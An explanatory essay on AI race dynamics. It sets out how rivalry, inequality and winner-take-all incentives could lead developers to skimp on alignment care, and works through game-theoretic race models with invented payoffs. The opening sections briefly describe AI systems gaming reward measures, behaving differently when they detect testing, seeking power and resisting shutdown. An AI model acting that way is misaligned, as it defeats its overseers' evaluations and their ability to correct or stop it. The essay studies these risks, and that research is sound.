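# Inequality, competition and social Darwinism as causes of an unaligned superintelligence

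## The argument, its premises and its terms

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that rivalry between developers or states, concentrated wealth and a creed that favours the strong make it more likely that the makers of the first superintelligence will take too little care and that it will not share human aims. The argument is more about the incentives of the people who build AI than about the machines. Most of those people may want a safe result, but each is competing with a close rival. Game theorists, philosophers and AI researchers have supplied different parts of the argument. The main objection comes from people who accept that superintelligence could be dangerous but doubt that spreading wealth could do much to reduce the danger.

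### Superintelligence, alignment and the cost of care

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence, which nobody has yet built, would be far more capable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The usual account is that one might arise through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that help engineers write code and design chips produce better successors, which help more, and so on. Rendall and colleagues think the coding agents on which AI engineers now rely may be an early stage of this process, though they also cite sceptics who expect procurement and production to hold back the economic effects. A fast explosion could turn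 a small lead into a very large one and leave little time to correct mistakes.

A superintelligence is unaligned if its aims are not those that its makers, or humanity, intended, even if it is not hostile. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that scores well on a measure standing in for what the developers want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to score well. Even a good measure does not determine a system's goals, because reward acts on behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. A system that behaved well in the laboratory could therefore behave quite differently once people rely on it. Testing is a limited safeguard, since advanced systems can frequently distinguish tests from real use and sometimes behave differently when tested.

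Having more power, having more resources and avoiding shutdown would each help with almost any goal. An unaligned superintelligence would therefore have reason to take things that people need and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants living where an engineer is about to build a hydroelectric dam. The engineer bears the ants no malice but will flood their anthill anyway.

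Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that same year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. Critch and Krueger (2020) argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that AI could threaten human survival without ever reaching human-level or fully general intelligence, so the argument about incentives might apply even before AI becomes superintelligent.

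Care here means finding out whether a system has the right aims and fixing it if it does not. Developers have to run evaluations before release, research training methods that may not work, and sometimes hold back a finished product. All of this takes people, computing power and time that could have gone into a more capable system. Rendall and colleagues say that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing safe AGI. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses the term "alignment tax" for the progress a developer gives up.

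### The five premises

1. Being first is worth far more than being second.
2. Care slows a developer down.
3. The winner takes the gain, while everyone bears the danger.
4. Concentrated wealth widens the gap between winning and losing, and it leaves the choice to the few who can afford to compete.
5. Those who take the most risk tend to win, and social Darwinist beliefs excuse them.

The conclusion is that the rivals build their systems with less care than they themselves would want.

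Premise 1 makes the contest a race. In an ordinary contest for a patent, Tan notes, the first firm gains a market advantage and the second still has a business. For AGI he sets the second mover's payoff at roughly zero, because he expects the first to dominate in military, geopolitical and economic affairs. Nobody can yet measure whether this modelling assumption is true, but rivals act on what they expect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for AI companies, argues that predictions of world-spanning dominance matter for competition because key decision-makers appear to believe them, whether or not they are true. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

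Premise 2 is strongest for the care that bears on an unaligned superintelligence, and weak for much of what companies call safety today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may face a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. A company that stops its chatbot from leaking customers' data has made a better chatbot, and it may win business by doing so. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* allows for this, arguing that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality and that, for many types of accident, fierce competition should produce a good deal of safety spending. The neglect it alleges is in forward-looking research on rare catastrophes, where a buyer would notice no difference.

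Premise 3 is that a misaligned AGI would harm others besides the developer who gains from releasing it. Tan's model counts the same catastrophe in both the winner's and the loser's payoffs. A rival who holds back therefore gains little protection, because the other side's mistake would harm him too. Jason Matheny, whose 2007 article Critch and Krueger quote, described extinction risks as market failures because a person who spends money on reducing them enjoys no perceptible benefit.

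*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a hypothetical case that shows how premises 1 and 3 work together. Military leaders estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control over superhuman AI weapons if they go ahead, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they refrain. If we assume for simplicity that going ahead removes the risk of defeat and that losing control means extinction, the leaders should refrain only if they think extinction is more than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 / 0.10). Leaders who already see the war as a struggle for existence may well not think so, and would then go ahead, exposing people who had no say in the decision to the same 10 percent risk of extinction.

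Premise 4 concerns the wider economy and has two parts. The first is about the stakes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if AI replaced most human labour, unemployment could leave individuals dependent on the owners of AI systems. Not being an owner would then be much worse than it is now. They add that those who profit most from an activity have an incentive to disregard its harm to others. The second part is that if only a few companies and governments can pay for the largest systems, they decide how much danger is acceptable for everyone.

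Premise 4 has the least support of the premises. The closest thing to a scholarly case for it is *Economic inequality and the long-term future* (Schmidt and Juijn, 2021), which argues that greater inequality could raise existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects) because it helps elites capture institutions, lowers trust, increases polarisation and may reinforce norms of competition. Schmidt and Juijn call this part of their case somewhat speculative. It also concerns income inequality within rich countries, which is quite different from the wealth of AI companies.

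Premise 5 makes one claim about outcomes and another about beliefs, and they need different evidence. The first is that if rigorous safety procedures slow firms down, the firms still in front after a few rounds of competition will mostly be the less careful ones. Hendrycks and colleagues add that companies that want to take more care are likely to be drawn into the race too. Competition could have these effects even if everyone involved deplored them. The second claim is that some people hold the social Darwinist belief that the victory of the strong is natural and therefore right, and that they find it easier to accept the risk. The opinion essay *AI maximalists and the danger of social Darwinism* traces the slogan "Embrace AI or be left behind" to this belief, but a slogan is poor evidence of what motivates developers.

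Two developers are enough to show how the conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose that each would like to test its next system for six months. Neither gains or loses ground if both test for six months or if both test for one, but after one month both systems are poorly tested. A developer who tests for six months while the other tests for one will come second, and by premise 1 second place is worth very little. Each therefore tests for one month, though each would have preferred both to take six. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same result among companies, which all invest less in safety than they would like while their relative positions stay much the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces economists' models of such contests back to work on patent races in 1979.

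Developers have recognised the danger too. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it worried about a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this passage in its case for joint safety research.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to conclude that developers will take too little care. Premises 4 and 5, if true, increase the pressure, but someone could reject both and still accept that conclusion. The further step to an unaligned superintelligence assumes that care makes a difference. If alignment turned out to be easy, hurried developers would get it right anyway. If it were impossible with any known method, five extra months of testing would help only if they persuaded someone to stop.

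The premises support only the conclusion that an unaligned superintelligence becomes more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that individually rational competition does not guarantee the level of safety that would be best for all, but does not always reduce safety either, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, likewise defines competitive dynamics as increasing the risk of unsafe releases. A careful developer could win the race, or a careless one could get lucky, without refuting the argument.

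### The counterargument

The main objection is to the remedy that premise 4 suggests: if inequality feeds the danger, share the gains. People have proposed many distributive arrangements, meaning rules that spread income, ownership or access, such as taxes, a basic income, profit-sharing pledges and public funds. The objection has three steps.

1. One actor with a decisive lead is enough to bring about the bad outcome.
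2. Distributive arrangements change who receives income, not who can build.
3. An actor with such a lead can ignore the arrangements.

The dominant actor may be a company, a state, a small group or an AI system. It becomes dominant when the others together can no longer check it; Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, is the extreme form. In a country where every household had the same income, that equality would not slow a laboratory about to finish a superintelligence. Afterwards, whoever controlled the system could refuse to pay the taxes that kept incomes equal, because the courts and police could no longer enforce them. If the dominant actor were the unaligned system itself, there would not even be a person to hold to a promise to pay. A personal essay, *AGI inequality is an existential threat*, comes close to this reasoning.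 It predicts that AGI will make corruption far more dangerous even where governments take equalising measures, and warns that in the worst case one person could control the fate of all of humanity.

Step 2 is true of a basic income that the state pays out of general taxation, but less obviously true of a rule that spreads ownership of computing power, because developers build with computing power. The objection and the original argument also concern different stages of the race. Premises 1 to 5 describe what rivals do while the outcome is still open, when a believable promise to the loser could make second place bearable and reduce the hurry. Tan proposes prize-sharing for this reason, alongside private liability for unsafe deployment. Step 3 describes what a winner does once nobody can stop it. Both the argument and the objection can be correct, in which case the success of prize-sharing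 depends on whether rivals would believe, before the race is over, a promise that the winner will later gain by breaking.

### Three inequalities

In this dispute, "inequality" can mean the gap in capability between rival developers, the gap between the winner's and the loser's shares of the prize, or the unequal distribution of wealth in society at large. Suppose laboratory B starts a year behind laboratory A, the winner expects to keep the whole prize, and the richest tenth of the population owns 60 percent of all wealth. Any one of these could change while the other two stayed the same.

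| What happens | B's lag behind A | Split of the prize, winner to loser | Wealth of the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12 months | 100 to 0 | 60% |
| B steals A's research | 1 month | 100 to 0 | 60% |
| A and B sign a binding pledge to share the prize | 12 months | 70 to 30 | 60% |
| The state taxes large inheritances of land and pays everyone a dividend | 12 months | 100 to 0 | 45% |

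The three kinds of inequality can affect the danger in different ways. A wide gap in capabilities may give the leader time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued this in 2024, urging the United States to stay well ahead of China so that it could spend part of its lead on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned, and a long lead is also the quickest way for one actor to become dominant. A wide gap between the winner's share and the loser's gives each rival more reason to hurry. Inequality of wealth in society would act more slowly, through the institutions and attitudes that Schmidt and Juijn describe. It isn't necessary for a race, since the Soviet Union allowed hardly any private fortunes and still raced the United States to build nuclear weapons. A government could therefore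 equalize household wealth without changing the race, and two laboratories in a very unequal country could slow down because they had agreed on a consolation prize for the loser.

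## Why rivals spend too little on safety

Two developers who would each prefer to test for six months can both end up testing for only one month. How much they lose, and whether they could escape this outcome, depends on how much the winner gains, how much care slows development and how bad a disaster would be. Game theorists study such cases by assigning a number to each outcome and working out which choice is best for each side.

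### Two developers, with numbers

In an invented example, developers A and B each choose to be Careful or Fast. The first to finish wins a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one is Fast and the other Careful, the Fast one wins 90 percent of the time. The winner's system causes a disaster 5 percent of the time if the winner was Careful and 25 percent of the time if the winner was Fast. A disaster leaves both developers with nothing.

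A developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance that its system then causes no disaster, times 100. If both are Careful, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. A Fast developer facing a Careful one can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 100 = 67.5, and its rival can expect 0.1 × 0.95 × 100 = 9.5. If both are Fast, each can expect 0.5 × 0.75 × 100 = 37.5. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

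| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 47.5, 47.5 | 9.5, 67.5 |
| A is Fast | 67.5, 9.5 | 37.5, 37.5 |

A does better by being Fast whether B is Careful (67.5 against 47.5) or Fast (37.5 against 9.5). The same is true for B, so both are Fast. Each gets 37.5 instead of the 47.5 it would get if both were Careful, and the chance of a disaster rises from 5 to 25 percent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both being Fast is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone.

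This can happen even if neither developer is reckless. A could promise to be Careful, but B would have little reason to believe it, since A would gain 20 by breaking the promise. The payoffs exclude harm to people outside the two companies, although the danger to them has risen fivefold.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Real developers can vary how much care they take, and there may be more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for both. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system succeeds,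 where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind whose system succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The invented example above has an enmity of 1, because a team gets 0 whether it loses or there is a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so a larger µ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking. If µ is 10, two teams typically differ by about 3 points in capability, while a team that drops all its precautions gains only 1 point. If µ is 0.1, that 1 point outweighs any difference in capability.

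Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium for three states of knowledge. In the simplest, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought AI researchers at the time were in a similar position, knowing their own resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε.

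- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its system is now riskier, so it loses ε/n.

The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety (s = 1) if that number is above 1. The chance of a disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill matters more.

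In the second case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk.

When every capability is public, only the top two teams matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up could catch up by choosing a safety level of s − Δ, and its system would then succeed with probability s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader therefore picks s = Δ/e, which leaves the runner-up no reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of a disaster falls to 40 percent.

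Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a few sample values:

| Weight of skill (µ) | Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

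The percentages show which changes raise or lower the danger, but they are not forecasts, since nobody knows what µ or e would be for real laboratories. Lower enmity and a greater weight on skill reduce the danger in every column. More teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, at µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among five teams is rarely weak.

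Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that danger is lowest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Publishing every team's progress could therefore make a race more dangerous.

The finding that a race is more dangerous when rivals know each other's capabilities has not held up well. In the original model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, which no real research project can count on. In a 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager varied how decisive a small lead is and found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In a less decisive race, many rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less hard,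 and this outweighs the harm done when two learn that they are close. The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's unsafe system can cause a disaster too, each side has a reason to rely on the other's precautions, and the danger grows. The published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), kept the finding that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

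### What enmity measures

The word suggests hatred, but e is only the difference between what a team gets if it wins and what it gets if a rival wins. It measures how unequal the outcome is. If teams cared only about money and the winner took everything, e would be 1. If they split the prize 70 to 30, the loser would get three sevenths of what the winner gets, and e would be about 0.57. (What a split does to the two-developer example comes later, with the proposals for sharing the gains.)

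Premise 4, the claim about concentrated wealth, enters the model through e, the level of enmity. If concentrated wealth makes coming second worse, e rises and every team takes fewer precautions. But e measures the enmity of the people competing in the race, so it would not change if the founders of the second-placed laboratory expected to be rich either way. Enmity can also be high where money hardly matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft on races between states, gives the example of a new American weapon. Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to catch up, whereas Russia might.

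Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wrote in *Time* that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it may matter a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune. In the model's terms, people with a high e are setting the level of safety for people whose e is close to 0.

The finding that enmity makes races more dangerous is more robust than the finding about information. Emery and colleagues found this effect in all three information conditions, and it was strongest when a small lead was enough to win. Stafford and colleagues built a model with a different structure, in which more enmity either raises the danger or leaves it unchanged.

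### If care costs little speed

Premise 2 is that care slows a developer down. If care had no such effect, Fast would beat Careful only half the time in the two-developer example. A Careful developer could then expect 47.5 and a Fast one 37.5, whatever the rival did, so both would choose Careful without needing an agreement.

A moderate advantage from haste is enough to reverse this and create the dilemma. Against any rival, Fast is the better choice once it beats Careful more than about 63 percent of the time, and Careful is better when that figure is below about 61 percent. Similarly, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know nothing about capabilities take every precaution as soon as µ reaches en.

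In a model by Stafford and colleagues, research that makes powerful systems cheaper to build safely does not always help. Two states try to be first to use a risky technology. Each period, a state may wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of finishing first, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too. Each state's knowledge grows by chance over time, and a state that reaches the highest of three levels can deploy without danger, so waiting is worthwhile if the rival also waits.

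In one numerical case with low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind waits. Above 20 percent the leader waits too, and if the states draw level they deploy only the weaker version. A technical improvement that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 could therefore raise the danger over the whole race, because states would start using a version they had held back as too risky. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They suggest that fully autonomous weapons could be a real example, since partial progress might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough. They do not conclude that safety research is generally harmful, because when enmity is high, states may already be willing to deploy their most powerful weapons, and making those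 weapons safer reduces the danger.

### If disaster is worse than defeat

In the model so far, losing the race is as bad for a developer as a disaster. Most people would think a disaster worse, so suppose that it lowers both developers' payoffs by D, whichever of them caused it.

If B is Careful, A gains 20 in expected winnings by being Fast, but the chance of a disaster rises by 18 points, from 5 to 23 percent. Being Careful is worthwhile for A if 0.18 × D is more than 20, which means D must be above about 111, a little more than the prize. If B is Fast, A gives up 28 in expected winnings by being Careful and lowers the chance of a disaster only from 25 to 23 percent, because B would nearly always win. Being Careful is then worthwhile only if D is above 1,400, fourteen times the prize.

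Between 111 and 1,400, each developer does best by doing what the other does. With D at 200, the payoffs are these:

| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 37.5, 37.5 | −36.5, 21.5 |
| A is Fast | 21.5, −36.5 | −12.5, −12.5 |

This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both developers are Careful and one where both are Fast. Both developers prefer the careful one, but they can still end up in the fast one. A should be Careful only if it thinks B is more than 60 percent likely to be Careful.

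The example also shows how much premise 3, that everyone bears the danger, matters. If the damage fell only on the developer that caused it, 111 would fall to 100 and 1,400 to about 233. Shared danger hardly changes the temptation to hurry when the rival is careful. It mainly affects a developer whose rival is already hurrying, because that developer's own care does so little to protect it. A liability rule that made whoever caused a disaster pay for it would address that problem.

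States can cut corners on safety even when a disaster would harm only the state that caused it. Stafford and colleagues tested this case in a variant of their model, and their main results held. They mention that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people as the United States rushed new aircraft into service in the Second World War. Stafford and colleagues assume throughout that a shared disaster is worse than losing, but states in the model still take the risk when enmity is high enough.

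The first nuclear test is a historical example. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Later calculations made this look very improbable, but some physicists were uneasy until the test in 1945. They went ahead partly because they feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. But Emery and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

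### Grace's case against the arms-race picture

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace argues that people too readily assume rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, and she compares three simple games. In the first, an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a player who alone builds them takes the other's possessions, worth 10. Building is then the better move whatever the other does. In the second, which she calls the suicide race, everything is destroyed if anyone builds, and nobody gains by building. In the third, building has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything; otherwise the ordinary arms race goes ahead. A player who builds alone has an expected payoff of −1, compared with 0 if both refrain. If the other player builds, the expected payoff is −6 for building and −10 for refraining. Each player therefore does best by doing what the other does.

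With her payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and above 90 percent no player should build, whatever the others do. She warns that the figures are made up and that human extinction would be a loss far greater than ten times the cost of building AI. If each player lost 1,000 from destruction, the lower threshold would drop to 0.9 percent. The upper one would stay at 90 percent, because in this game a second builder does not make destruction any likelier. So greater fear of extinction gives people more reason to hold back if others do, but it alone gives them no reason to hold back when someone else is building.

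A game designed for a 2026 experiment has the same three zones. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules. In each round, two companies choose safe or unsafe development. The unsafe choice always earns more in that round, but a company that has been unsafe may lose all its earnings at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the tipping points for companies that are always safe or always unsafe.

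| Game | Quantity that varies | Hurry whatever the rival does | Do as the rival does | Take care whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | Loss to each developer from a disaster (prize = 100) | below 111 | 111 to 1,400 | above 1,400 |
| Grace's third game | Chance that building destroys everything | below 45% | 45% to 90% | above 90% |
| Two-company experiment | Chance that an always-unsafe company loses everything | below 51.5% | 51.5% to 92.1% | above 92.1% |

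Grace also questions whether haste is wise even against a rival who is certain to hurry. In a more detailed model, she assumes that unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of making a mediocre state of affairs permanent. The opponent puts everything into speed, so a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of being first, but half of that player's safety work also protects the opponent's system. Her calculation still favours investing fully in safety, because a fairly safe victory for the opponent is worth more than an unsafe victory of one's own. This depends on the opponent being able and willing to use the safety work. Grace claims only that her models are better than the intuitions behind racing, not that they are good, and that the right speed is sensitive to many quantities nobody knows.

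In her *Time* essay she compares AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but someone sprints because he thinks Bob might, and that he can do it more carefully than Bob. In an ordinary arms race one side can get ahead and win, but in this one the winner may be advanced AI itself, an idea that Rendall and colleagues also discuss.

### Do states face a coordination game?

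*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument about the United States and China, using the racers' own assumptions. Those who want to race say that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, Katzke and Futerman reply, a state that lost control of such a system would face something capable of defeating a superpower. They add that the advantage would be decisive only if capabilities advanced very fast, which in theory is also when control is hardest to keep. On this view, the fear of disaster rises with the value of being first (premise 1), because a more powerful system would do more harm if control were lost.

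Their argument does not require leaders to put humanity first. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own system would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it regards Chinese dominance and human extinction as equally bad, it will build. But the 20 percent is a guess about China, and a credible agreement could bring it below 10. They therefore model the race as a trust dilemma, a type of coordination game. If both states hold back, each gets a payoff of 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. So a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is more than one in nine, which means inspections need not be perfect. They also expect a project of this size to be hard to hide, since it would need enormous data centres.

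*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the prisoner's dilemma model, arguing that when one state races, its opponent becomes more likely to race. This matters much more in a coordination game, where a state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side races regardless.

I find Katzke and Futerman's argument persuasive for states that share their estimate of the danger, but much less so for states that don't.

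The careful equilibrium depends on each developer's estimate of the risk, and one optimistic developer is enough to undo it. In the invented example with D at 200, a developer who thought a Fast win carried a 10 percent chance of disaster instead of 25 percent would be back in a prisoner's dilemma and would hurry against any rival. A rival who accepted the 25 percent figure, but knew of the other's optimism, would then have to hurry too.

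Rivals can also spend too little on safety because they misunderstand the game they are in. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace distinguishes whether people are going fast from whether going fast serves their interests, since the word "race" blurs the two. She imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the prize first, while nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city learns nothing about what is inside by watching the others. Their behavior still matters to it in a coordination game, though, because a rival that wrongly believes it must race will still race.

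### Pacing, secrecy and time

In most of these games, each side chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note this about the model of Armstrong and colleagues and a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors. In their own model, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold.

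A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. Their result has the familiar three zones:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot keep to the safe pace for good.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
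- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at every stage is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one case between them, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races on. Slowing down would reduce its earnings by about 1.5 percent, so it keeps racing. It would slow down if it expected its rival to do the same. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries and makes pacing easier.

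The firms in this model care only about profit, so the middle and upper zones are more encouraging than they might look. Firms that also counted the harm to everyone else would pace at a lower hazard. The model also complicates the lesson about enmity. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, a larger β, meaning that each firm's progress hurts the other more, makes pacing possible at a lower hazard, because the two firms gain less by racing together. The upper boundary doesn't change, so racing remains an equilibrium over the same range of hazards. β differs from the e in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which describes what happens when a race ends, but it is still a reason not to assume that all kinds of rivalry have the same effect.

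Secrecy can undermine pacing when firms are able to respond to each other over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms develop AI models internally and reveal them only after a delay. Provided that the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, pacing in the middle zone survives only if the delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities made things worse, but their teams could not respond to what they learned. Where firms can respond, openness lets each see that the other is keeping to the pace.

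### Capable laggards

The danger also depends on how far apart the rivals are, and the closest race is not always the most dangerous. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state that is behind but still has a decent chance of winning with inferior technology may deploy it before understanding it, because it expects to lose otherwise. If the state catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the danger falls. They compare this to a footrace in which runners who are level have little reason to cheat, runners far behind give up, and runners slightly behind can win only by cheating. The leader may then take more risk too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

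This happens only if enmity and the chance that the weaker technology works are both high. Stafford and colleagues prove that, for some ranges of the other quantities, the outcome depends on the product of these two. If that product is no more than twice the disaster risk of the better-understood version, neither state takes any risk. Above that level a tie is more dangerous than a gap, and above a second, higher level a gap is more dangerous than a tie. These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium, so real states that failed to coordinate could do worse.

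The same pattern appears with three states. The safest arrangement is one leader and two laggards when enmity is low, and a three-way tie when enmity is high and the inferior technology is workable. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either.

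## Whether fewer developers would be safer

Many models of AI races have only two or three rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets the number vary. In its model, the race becomes more dangerous as more firms join, which is an awkward result for anyone who dislikes both rivalry and inequality.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI brings disaster but delays its arrival. If the industry's total resources stay the same, splitting them among more firms shifts spending towards speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

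An invented example with the same features shows why. An industry has 60 units of resources, shared equally among its firms, and the race is a lottery. Each unit that a firm spends on speed gives it one ticket, and there are also 10 blank tickets. One ticket is drawn, and the firm that holds it reaches AGI. If the ticket is blank, nobody does. The chance that the winner's AGI causes a disaster equals the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others. In a disaster, every firm loses 100, whoever caused it.

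A firm with no rivals does best by spending 10 of its 60 units on speed. It buys tickets only to make AGI more likely, and beyond 10 units the extra danger outweighs that gain. With a second firm, each ticket also lowers the rival's chance of winning, so both firms spend a larger share on speed. The table shows the outcome when each firm has chosen its best share, given what the others do.

| Firms | Resources per firm | Chance of disaster if someone reaches AGI | Average payoff per firm if someone reaches AGI | Chance of disaster if every firm's resources double |
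|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 16.7% | +67 | 13.7% |
| 2 | 30 | 22.7% | +16 | 21.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 6 | 10 | 27.4% | −15 | 28.1% |

The danger rises more between one firm and two than between two firms and six.

### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms can expect to gain from reaching AGI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the invented example, the critical size is three firms. With six, each has only a one-in-six chance of the prize but bears the full cost of any disaster.

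Dziuda explains why a firm in that position would stay in the race in an account of the paper by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A disaster would hit the firms whether or not they were in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." In the example, each of the six firms can expect to lose about 9.5, allowing for the chance that nobody reaches AGI. A firm that spent nothing on speed could expect to lose about 15.8, because the other five would still expose it to their mistakes. All six therefore race, although each would prefer that nobody did.

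According to the Harris School account, this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology that might cause it. Their behavior could also come from a sincere belief that their own company will be more careful than its rivals, or from plain inconsistency. The model shows only that warning about the technology is compatible with racing to build it.

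In the paper's model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous if there are more.

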